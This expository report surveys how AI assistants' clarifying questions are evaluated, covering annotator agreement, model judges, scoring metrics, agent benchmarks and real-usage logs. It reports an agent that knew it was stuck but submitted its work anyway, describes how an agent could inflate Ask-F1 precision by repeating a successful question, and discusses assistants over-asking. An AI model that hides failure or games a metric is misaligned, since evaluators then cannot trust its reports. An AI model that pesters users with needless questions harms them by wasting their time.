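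The kind of question is a little harder to label, with kappas between 0.64 and 0.84 in the earlier studies of human dialogue. Judges should find it among the easier items to label whether the user has already answered, because they can point to the turn that contains the answer.

Agreement falls when annotators have to judge an implicit question. Wu and colleagues trained three linguistics students to check whether such questions were well formed, whether the intended sentence answered them, whether they used only ideas a reader would already have, and whether they fitted the sentence that prompted them. On a sample of 200 questions, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that can handle several annotators, was between 0.48 and 0.56. All three students agreed on whether a question was well formed in 91% of cases, but on the other criteria in only 57–64%. When they discussed their disagreements,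 almost all came from borderline cases or different interpretations of the article.

Other approaches have had similar results. *A Topicality-Driven QUD Model for Discourse Processing* (Fu, Nederhof and Ollagnier, 2025) describes agreement as moderate in earlier work that arranged a text's implicit questions in a tree. In *Identifying Questions Under Discussion in Naturalistic Discourse*, Mulligan and Rawlins had ten people per sentence infer the questions behind radio interviews, partly to test the assumption that only one question is current at a time. Decker and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Mulligan and Rawlins also found moderate agreement.

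Their own study is the largest recent test with conversations. They used a language model to generate 7,124 questions from 60 British dialogues, and two annotators rated each question on a nine-label scale. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.36 on how much a question mattered and 0.53 on whether someone answered it. Counting near misses as partial agreement raised the first figure to as much as 0.53. Annotators agreed most on questions about gaps in the transcript and questions that just repeated what someone had said. They agreed least on which questions were unrelated to the conversation and which "must be answered", the two judgments closest to those an evaluator needs to make.

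These dialogues are harder to judge than most requests to an assistant. Someone chatting with a friend may have no particular goal, while a restaurant's booking form limits what a request can leave open. Judges of clarifying questions might therefore agree more than judges of these dialogues, at least for simple tasks.

Judges sometimes disagree because some are stricter than others. *Multimodal QUD* (Wu, Rudman and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists to judge questions raised by the figures in their own papers. Two co-authors of the same paper independently judged whether each of 40 questions was relevant to the paper's main argument, and they agreed on 75%. After they discussed the guidelines and one of them adjusted their labels, they agreed on 97.5%. The higher agreement shows that they could settle most of their differences, but not that they would agree on new questions. To test that,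 the evaluator needs them to label a fresh sample after the discussion.

### Why one person's choice is a poor answer key

In *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, Madureira and Schlangen (2024) argue that an assistant can't learn when to ask questions from recorded human conversations. A recording contains only one person's reaction at each point, although others might have reacted differently. It also doesn't show what that person understood or why they chose to speak. Anyone who reads it later is an overhearer, who can't check their understanding and may not know what the speakers knew about each other. The same problems arise if we skip the coding sheet and judge the assistant by whether a person asked a question in the same situation.

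They tested this in a small pilot with CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another recreates it. Three annotators read the dialogue up to each of 90 points and decided whether to ask for clarification. The original player had asked at half of these points. One annotator asked 36% of the time and another 85%. Agreement among the three annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.10, and it fell to 0.02 when the researchers counted the original player as a fourth.

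The pilot is too small to show how much people differ in general. The argument also applies mainly to single choices. If 50 people responded at each point, an assistant could learn what share of them would ask, but that share wouldn't show whether asking was worthwhile.

Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, studied the same game on a larger scale. They measured how uncertain a drawing program was about which clip art to use and about its size, position and orientation. They then tried to use this uncertainty to predict when human players had asked questions. The predictions had an average precision of 0.188, compared with 0.142 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

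Part of the reason was that the players themselves were inconsistent:

| Missing from the first instruction | Instructions | Followed by a question | Share of those questions about the missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,274 | 23% | 27% |
| Location | 240 | 49% | 48% |

Multiplying the percentages shows that players asked about a missing size only about 6% of the time and a missing location about 24%. They may have guessed or expected to hear more later. *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games* (2023), an analysis of the same data, notes that players could undo their actions, which makes guessing less risky. It also cautions that a dialogue without questions may mean that nothing was unclear or that the player didn't bother to ask.

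When Testoni and Fernández let the program ask a question whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold, it recreated the scenes more accurately than a version trained to ask when people had asked. An evaluator who treated the human players' choices as correct could have marked many of those helpful questions as unnecessary.

Madureira and Schlangen suggest showing annotators several possible questions for the same moment and having them decide which are acceptable. Similarly, the coding sheet lets a judge mark a question as well asked even if they would have risked a guess themselves.

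### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models. Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed example for clarifying questions in *AGENT-CQ*, which studied search queries. They prompted GPT-4o to act as three annotators, one strict, one typical and one lenient. Each scored questions from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, including whether the question stayed on topic, sought missing information and was likely to improve the search. The final score was the average of the three annotators' scores.

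The simulated annotators agreed closely, with weighted kappas between 0.66 and 0.90. This is weaker evidence than similar agreement among people, because all three annotators were the same model with different prompts and amounts of randomness, and so could make the same mistakes.

To check the simulated annotators, Siro and colleagues had 30 crowdworkers rank sets of five questions from most to least helpful. Each set contained one question written by a person and four from different AI systems, and three workers ranked each set. The workers and the simulated annotators both put the same GPT-4 system first overall and the human-written questions last. The simulated annotators may have favored questions written by a related model, but the crowdworkers' ranking suggests that this wasn't the only reason for their ranking.

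This check supports using the scores to compare systems, but not to judge individual questions. Judges can agree on which of five systems is best while disagreeing about many of the questions. The crowdworkers also ranked only by helpfulness, so the check didn't test the seven criteria separately. The model's scores on most of the criteria correlated with its overall score (0.90 for usefulness), so they may reflect a single general impression. None of the criteria covered whether the system should have asked a question at all.

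A second test in the same study shows the danger of relying on agreement among models. Judges compared real and simulated users' answers for naturalness. The simulated annotators had a kappa of 0.81 and the crowdworkers agreed among themselves 89% of the time, but the two groups agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

Other studies have compared judgments one by one. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), a GPT judge agreed with people on 84% of judgments about clarifying questions for images (kappa 0.66). In *AmbiSteer* (2026), people and a model labeled whether a response to an ambiguous question showed a particular behavior, such as asking for clarification. On one set of 100 responses, kappa was 0.93 between two people, and 0.78 and 0.80 between the model and each of them.

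Models do worse when they have to work out what matters. In the study of scientific figures, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's judgments with the scientists'. The model and the scientists agreed on 93% of judgments about grammar but only 64% of judgments about whether a question was relevant to the paper's main argument. The scientists called about 90% of the questions relevant, so a judge that always answered "relevant" would have agreed with them far more often than the model did.

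Models can also misread what a question implies. *DRInQ* (2026) tested twelve models on this, and most scored around 60%, compared with 89% for people. In one case, someone asks "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while the model took it to imply that the other person clearly couldn't manage alone. Stronger models may have narrowed the gap, but an evaluator should test the model they plan to use before relying on it to judge what a user meant.

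The direction of a judge's mistakes matters as much as their number, because mistakes that mostly go the same way don't cancel out, however large the sample. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters agreed on 88% of answers to legal questions. But the model rejected answers that the raters had accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted answers they had rejected in only 0.9%. It therefore put the share of correct answers at 62%, compared with the raters' 72%.

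Rare labels make this worse. Suppose that 10 of 100 questions are over-asked and a model judges 90% of each group correctly. It will flag 9 of the 10 over-asked questions, but also 9 of the other 90. The evaluator would conclude that 18% of the questions are over-asked, nearly twice the true rate.

Using fewer categories can help a model judge agree with human experts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when users disagree with them. One item had four labels for what happened to the model's original claim. Even where two experts agreed on the label, the model judge matched them only 45% of the time. Reducing the labels to two, for whether the model kept or dropped its claim, raised agreement to 85%. An evaluator could likewise start with "worth asking" and "not worth asking", then have people sort the second group into irrelevant and over-asked questions.

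### Keeping real disagreement

If three judges call a question well asked and two call it over-asked, a majority vote records it as well asked and hides how close the vote was. The evaluator can instead record 60% and 40%. *ORCA* (2025), which scores answers to questions about audio recordings, takes this approach and treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of real ambiguity. With only five judges the percentages are rough, so a split of three to two shouldn't be treated as very different from two to three.

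Discarding disputed cases can hide patterns. Decker and colleagues found differences between types of conversation when they kept both annotators' ratings, but none when they used only the questions the two agreed on. The smaller sample may partly explain why they found no differences.

But some disagreement comes from mistakes or vague instructions. To tell the difference, evaluators should have judges write down their reasons. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026), a study of how people interpret links within texts, found that annotators sometimes reasoned in very similar ways but reached different decisions. Their comments also recorded doubts and other possible interpretations.

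Judges could note the numbers behind their verdict. In the restaurant example without a deposit, asking about the date is worthwhile if the chance that the user means the later Friday is above 7%. If one judge puts that chance at 5% and another at 10%, they disagree about how people use "this Friday", which the evaluator could investigate. If both say 5% but one thinks answering takes almost no effort, they disagree about the demand on the user's time, and the evaluator may have to report both verdicts.

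### Checking a new scheme

No published study appears to have applied a scheme like this one, based on questions under discussion and the value of an answer, to the questions AI assistants ask. The closest is *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, which took dialogues from a building task that linguists had annotated for ambiguity and checked whether models' questions addressed it. It checked only phrases that could refer to more than one object or place, and the dialogues contained 16 of these. The best model asked relevant questions about 5 of them, and the human players about none. One person did the coding, so there is no measure of agreement between coders, and the study didn't measure whether the questions were useful.

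There is some evidence that linguistic categories can help model judges. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, gave a language model a list of the ways a query can be underspecified, which significantly improved its ability to detect such queries. But Huang classified users' queries rather than assistants' questions.

Anyone who adopts the coding sheet will therefore have to validate it:

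1. Have several people label a small sample, discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions.
2. Have people who didn't write the instructions label a new sample independently. It should contain enough irrelevant and over-asked questions to measure agreement on each.
3. Report agreement separately for every item, with the raw counts.
4. Compare any model judge with the human labels question by question, and check whether its mistakes lean in one direction.
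5. Change one fact at a time and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Adding a deposit to the restaurant request should turn the question about the date from over-asked to well asked.
6. Run the assistant many times with and without the questions. Those that judges called well asked should improve the results, on average, by more than they cost the user.

The fifth check is especially important because agreement alone can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, such as ignoring how much the assistant already knew.

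## Scoring an assistant over many conversations

Once judges have labelled the questions, the evaluator can combine the labels into a score for the whole assistant. The score can reflect whether the assistant asked for clarification when a request needed it, how much the answers improved the result, and how many questions it asked. An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the choice of metric can determine which assistant ranks higher.

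### How the metric decides the ranking

Suppose two assistants handle the same 100 requests, 30 of which need a clarifying question. Assistant X asks one on 60 requests, including 27 of the 30. Assistant Y asks one on 20 requests, including 18 of the 30.

*Precision* is the share of an assistant's questions that the requests needed, and *recall* is the share of needed questions that the assistant asked. The F1 score is high only if both are high:

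F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

X has a precision of 27/60 = 0.45 and a recall of 27/30 = 0.90, so its F1 is 0.60. Y has a precision of 18/20 = 0.90 and a recall of 18/30 = 0.60, so its F1 is 0.72.

Net value can give a different ranking. Suppose that each needed question improves the result by 0.5, and that every question costs the user either 0.05 or 0.15. The table also includes an assistant that asks on every request:

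| | X | Y | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Needed questions asked, out of 30 | 27 | 18 | 30 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Improvement before costs | 13.5 | 9 | 15 |
| Net value at 0.05 per question | 10.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Net value at 0.15 per question | 4.5 | 6 | 0 |

X scores higher than Y if the penalty per question is below 0.1125, and lower if it is above. This is because X asks 40 more questions, 9 of which were needed and add 4.5 in total, or 0.1125 per extra question. F1 favors Y at any penalty, since its formula includes neither the benefit of an answer nor the penalty for a question. An evaluator who looked only at the results would choose the assistant that always asks.

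The ranking also depends on how many requests need a question. X asks on 90% of the requests that need a question and 47% of those that don't, while Y asks on 60% and 3%. If only 10 of the 100 requests needed a question, Y would lead by 2.6 to 1.9 even at the lower penalty per question. If all 100 did, X would lead by 31.5 to 21 even at the higher penalty. The test requests should therefore resemble the ones real users make. Publishing the raw counts would also let readers apply their own penalties.

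### Measuring what an answer adds

The figure of 0.5 for the benefit of an answer was an assumption, but evaluators can measure it. In *fact-level masking*, they remove a fact that a task needs and check how much of the lost performance the model recovers by asking a question. Toles and colleagues did this with trivia problems:

1. They took a problem and the facts needed to solve it, usually two or three.
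2. They deleted one of these facts at random.
3. The model they were testing read what was left and asked one question.
4. An answering model replied with the sentence that seemed to fit the question best. It could choose the deleted fact, one of the other needed facts, or one of about 39 irrelevant ones.
5. A third model tried to solve the problem with all the facts, with one missing, and with the reply added.

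They scored each solution from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer, and then calculated:

Recovery = 100% × (score with the reply − score with the fact missing) / (score with all the facts − score with the fact missing)

On a set of 400 problems, the third model scored 71.7 with all the facts and 53.0 with one missing. Replies to questions written by a person raised the score to 68.8. These questions therefore recovered 15.8 of the 18.7 lost points, or 84%. The 2025 results were:

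| Who asked | Recovery on 400 problems | Recovery on all 7,404 problems |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 84% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 39% | 37% |
| A program that repeated the problem | 30% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 27% |

The person was one of the researchers, and the models are now old. But the program that repeated the problem shows a weakness that could affect newer models too. It didn't ask for any specific information, yet it recovered 30% of the lost performance, probably because the answering model favored sentences that shared words with the question.

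The results also show that retrieving the deleted fact doesn't always improve the answer. Toles and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the questions it had asked that retrieved the deleted fact. On the 400 problems, the trained model retrieved this fact more often than GPT-4o (189 times to 145) but improved the final answer less often (72 times to 80).

For about 72% of the problems, no available reply would have improved the answer. For example, the third model might be able to supply the deleted fact itself or guess the answer without it. Questions about such facts have no value under Recovery, which is consistent with the idea that a reply has value only if it changes what the assistant does.

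### Finding the gaps in software tasks

Fact-level masking has the model ask exactly one question, but later benchmarks let agents decide when to ask and when to stop. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks that involve changing software or querying databases and had annotators create three to five gaps in each. Some gaps are missing details, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be in a question about motor racing. Others are ambiguities or contradictions. The agent can question a simulated human, who reveals a detail only if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

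Their main metric, Ask-F1, combines the share of questions that target a gap (precision) with the share of gaps the agent asks about (recall). An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. In April, the results included:

| | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with no gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases: GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 17.3% | 86.0% |
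| Databases: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 35.3% | 88.7% |
| Databases: Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.3% | 67.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 5.3% | 84.7% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 9.4% | 69.1% |

A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The agents solved far fewer tasks when they had to ask, partly because they had to close every gap. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 14% of the time, if the chances were independent. In the X and Y example, every needed question added the same amount, but here the first three answers may add nothing without the fourth.

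Many of the gaps become visible only once the work has started. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. An evaluator checking whether an agent asked too few questions must therefore examine both the original request and what the agent discovered while working.

An assistant can also notice a gap and still not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. An older benchmark, CLAMBER (2024), had shown a similar problem. According to the summary in *AgentAbstain*, models struggled to ask good questions about ambiguous queries even when they detected the ambiguity.

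Newer agents do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0, compared with 9.7 for GPT-5.4. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 on the leaderboard but about 24 in the April results, so some testing conditions may have changed.

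Agents can almost never solve these tasks without the hidden details, so the best ones must now be asking about most of them. But a ranking by tasks solved doesn't measure how many unnecessary questions they ask. Each agent also receives instructions to ask a knowledgeable person for help when it can't find something out. An agent might ask less without that encouragement.

### Asking before building something new

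*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. In each task, the agent receives an incomplete request for new software, can question a simulated client without limit, and then must build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

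For two smaller models, Li and colleagues also varied what the agent could learn and when:

| Tasks passed | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions during coding too | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking before coding recovered 62% of the lost performance for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash, as measured by the recovery formula from fact-level masking. These results are good evidence that asking helps when a request leaves out a lot.

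The agents still asked too little. When they stopped, the client had fully revealed only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The agents knew somewhat more than this, because these figures exclude partly revealed requirements.

Both models did worse when they could keep asking questions while coding. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers as the code changed. Agents in this study could inspect the client's files before they started coding, so the result need not conflict with the finding that many gaps appear only after work begins. A sensible approach might be to inspect the files first, then ask questions, and then code.

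Neither benchmark measures only how well an assistant asks questions. Even when given all the requirements, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash failed 29%. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) found something similar with a simulated user who starts with incomplete instructions, reveals the rest gradually, and criticizes the work. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks as usual under these conditions, but missing information was rarely the only cause of their remaining failures, since the agents also introduced bugs and forgot requirements. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) also found that better coding models aren't always better at resolving problems through dialogue.

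### Using websites for other people

Agents that use websites on someone's behalf tend to ask even less. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tests them with simulated users who have different personalities and often leave out requirements, mostly in tasks that involve finding information. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8% of the time. No other model asked more than 5% of the time.

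The questions were also poorly chosen. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% were probably reasonable, because some users had told the agent to let them review the plan first. On tasks where the agent had to take an action, agents asked in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review first and in 16% of the cases where the user told them to go ahead.

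*EgoUseBench* (November 2026) shows agents images from the user's point of view and has them select the item the user means on a website. It also checks whether the agents that succeeded knew which item that was. For two agents, Terra and Gemini, the ambiguity was unresolved in 38 of 44 successful runs, and each agent had received a clarifying answer in only one run. A score based on the outcome would count these guesses the same as informed choices.

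Some of the guesses may have been reasonable. The two agents succeeded in 44 of 56 runs, which is better than choosing at random between two items. If the user could easily return the wrong item, guessing might have been the right decision. The evaluator can't tell from the outcome alone whether the agent weighed the risk or failed to notice it.

These benchmarks suggest that current models ask too little when a request hides several requirements, especially when they are using websites. The best agents have become much better at software and database tasks, at least when their instructions encourage them to ask. Over-asking is mostly a problem with individual questions. The same model can miss something important and ask about something the user has already said, so asking more often would not fix both problems.

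### What happens with real users

Benchmarks can't show how often assistants ask in everyday use. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied this in conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. They compared these with an older collection in which a person played the part of the assistant:

| | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
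| Assistant's turns that clarify something | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant's turns that give much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's turns that clarify something | 6% | 3% |
| User's turns that correct the assistant or reword a request | 23% | 7% |

According to the paper's summary, language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the models' users, who have a different role. The models clarified as often as the human assistants did.

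The larger difference was in follow-up questions, which ask for additional information. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the language models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The follow-ups probably include most of the dependent questions, such as "How many people are coming?" So in these logs, the models seem to have asked too few questions about the task, but asked what the user meant at a normal rate.

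These comparisons are limited because the users' tasks differed between the collections, the annotators' early disagreements were largely about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, and the models are several generations old. An earlier study, by Shaikh and others in 2024, also found that conversational agents often failed to check their understanding when they should have.

More recent evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to share. The agents sometimes worked for nearly an hour without stopping and rarely asked for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against their work in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure.

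A correction does not always mean the agent should have asked a question. A bug needs fixing even if the request was clear, and users may prefer reacting to a draft over answering questions in advance. The most common type of user in these sessions had a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail. An evaluator would need to read a sample of the corrections and count how many supplied information the agent could have asked for.

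Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used half a million sessions to study when its coding agent, Claude Code, pauses. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became more complex, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This is compatible with the finding that coding agents rarely ask, because interruptions are also rare. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

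Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped. These were the most common reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| Offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| Get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify the request itself. Most of the others still count as clarifying questions if the term covers anything the assistant asks to do the task better. Developers who report how often an agent "asks for clarification" should therefore specify which kinds of stops they count.

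The increase with complexity suggests that the agent can tell to some extent when it is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the agent asks the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as its planning mode may affect the results. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), which may be partly because Claude asked too few questions.

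Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. This is incomplete as a standard for evaluation. A request to book a table "this Friday" is slightly ambiguous, but whether the assistant should ask about the date depends on whether the user could lose a deposit. The advice also doesn't cover requests that are clear but missing details, unless "ambiguous" includes them.

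### Problems with simulated users

Nearly all these benchmarks use a language model to play the user, which often makes answering look easier than it is. In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, a well-aimed question always gets the exact detail the agent needs. Real users may not know the answer, may take hours to reply, or may ignore the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore separates whether the user can answer from whether the answer would help. It also found that extra questions can bring in irrelevant or unusable information that cancels out whatever else the agent learns.

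Simulated users also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. When an answer contradicted the task, the average score was 0.14, compared with 0.29 otherwise. In one case, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so the agent failed every time and was penalized for the simulator's mistake.

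Li and colleagues had a second model check the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. About 54% of those were wrong, or roughly 7% of all replies, and revision corrected most of the wrong ones. Checking is worthwhile, although a checker may share some of the client model's weaknesses.

The risk is greater when one model plays every part. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asks the questions, answers them as the user, and judges the conversation. A phrase that would confuse a person may not confuse another copy of the same model. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using different models and comparing the simulated replies with real users' replies. The simulator in *SWE-INTERACT* is based on real coding sessions, and Baumann and colleagues suggest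 using their collection to test other simulators.

### Problems with artificial gaps

Researchers often create incomplete requests by deleting something from complete ones. They then know what is missing, but the gaps may differ from those that users leave. People tend to leave out what they think the assistant knows or can decide, whereas a random deletion can remove a detail that nobody would omit.

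Trinh and colleagues reduced this problem by having people check that each gap was realistic. They also required that the agent couldn't guess the missing detail, and rejected tasks that models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking. These rules make the results easier to interpret, but they remove every case where a sensible guess would be good enough. Every task needs several questions, so the benchmark favors assistants like X that ask readily. It can detect badly aimed questions, but not whether an agent would pester a user whose request was already complete.

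To measure that, the evaluator has to include complete requests too. *AgentAbstain* pairs each case in which the agent shouldn't act yet with a similar one in which it should. An agent that always asks will fail one case in each pair.

Incomplete requests are common in real life. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* cites a 2024 analysis of the real software problems in an older benchmark, in which 76% of the descriptions were at least somewhat incomplete and 39% were too vague to determine what a successful solution would look like. But such figures vary between tasks, and the analysis didn't measure how many of the gaps a developer could have filled by looking at the code.

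Another weakness of Ask-F1's precision component is that it counts a question as relevant only if it targets a gap on the researchers' list, so a good question about something they overlooked lowers the score. Rephrasing a question that has already succeeded can also raise the score. Suppose an agent asks eight questions and four of them target a gap, for a precision of 50%. If it then rephrases a successful question eight times, its precision rises to 75%, although the user has gained nothing. Evaluators should count repeated questions as unnecessary.

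### Problems with a single cost

Most benchmarks either don't penalize questions or penalize them as if every user's time were equally valuable. Suppose that in the X and Y example, the right penalty per question is 0.05 for half the users, who are patient, and 0.15 for the other half, who are busy. With the average penalty of 0.10, X scores 7.5 and Y scores 7, so an evaluator would choose X for everyone, even though Y is better for the busy users. An assistant that behaved like X with patient users and like Y with busy ones would score 8.25.

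A fixed penalty can also shape how a model learns to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 32B by adding 0.3 to its reward for each question that targeted a gap and subtracting 0.1 for each one that didn't. On these numbers alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap, no matter how important the gap is or how busy the user is. A further reward for covering more of the gaps lowers this threshold. The training improved both precision and recall, and a model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks. But the same numbers could produce an assistant that interrupts a busy doctor too often.

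*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take the initiative, proposes a more flexible calculation. It subtracts one amount for interrupting the user and another for asking a question, and it requires the agent to estimate the user's attention and workload. An evaluator could approximate this by reporting separate scores for several kinds of user, such as someone waiting at the screen and someone in a meeting.

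Many benchmarks judge the first finished result, which overstates the value of asking in advance when users can request a change afterward. REVOIR asked about half as many questions once its simulated users could correct a poor answer.

### Whether pragmatic scores predict what users gain

A pragmatic score, such as the share of an assistant's questions that judges label well asked, would be most useful if it helped us estimate the benefit to users more accurately than we could from the task's outcome alone. No study seems to have directly tested whether it does. Tang and colleagues argue that a system's accuracy at deciding when to step in, measured on recorded data, doesn't by itself predict how much the system will help once people use it.

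Some of the benchmarks come close. After each conversation with the client, Li and colleagues asked the agent questions about what the client wanted, in a separate run so that the questions couldn't influence its work. When the agent answered correctly, its software passed the tests for that requirement 86–91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34–68% when it answered incorrectly. Across the nine models, the average score on these questions was strongly correlated with the share of tasks passed (0.89). This shows that agents that understand the client better tend to build the right software, but it doesn't show that the score measures anything the outcome doesn't.

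The only evidence from real users is indirect. Shaikh and colleagues found that 12% of conversations with ChatGPT began with a sign of misunderstanding, such as a user rewording an earlier request. After one such turn, the next also showed a misunderstanding 30% of the time. So a pragmatic label can predict trouble later in the conversation. But the first misunderstanding may not have caused the next one, since some requests are difficult from start to finish.

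A direct test would need real users with tasks of their own. Judges would apply the coding sheet to each conversation without seeing how it ended, while other people checked whether the assistant had completed the task. Later, the users would report whether they had used the result, how much they had to fix, and whether the questions had been worth answering. If the judges' labels and task completion together predicted these reports better than task completion alone, evaluators would have a good reason to collect the labels. The two measures are most likely to differ when an assistant succeeds by a lucky guess, or gets everything right after asking a dozen unnecessary questions.
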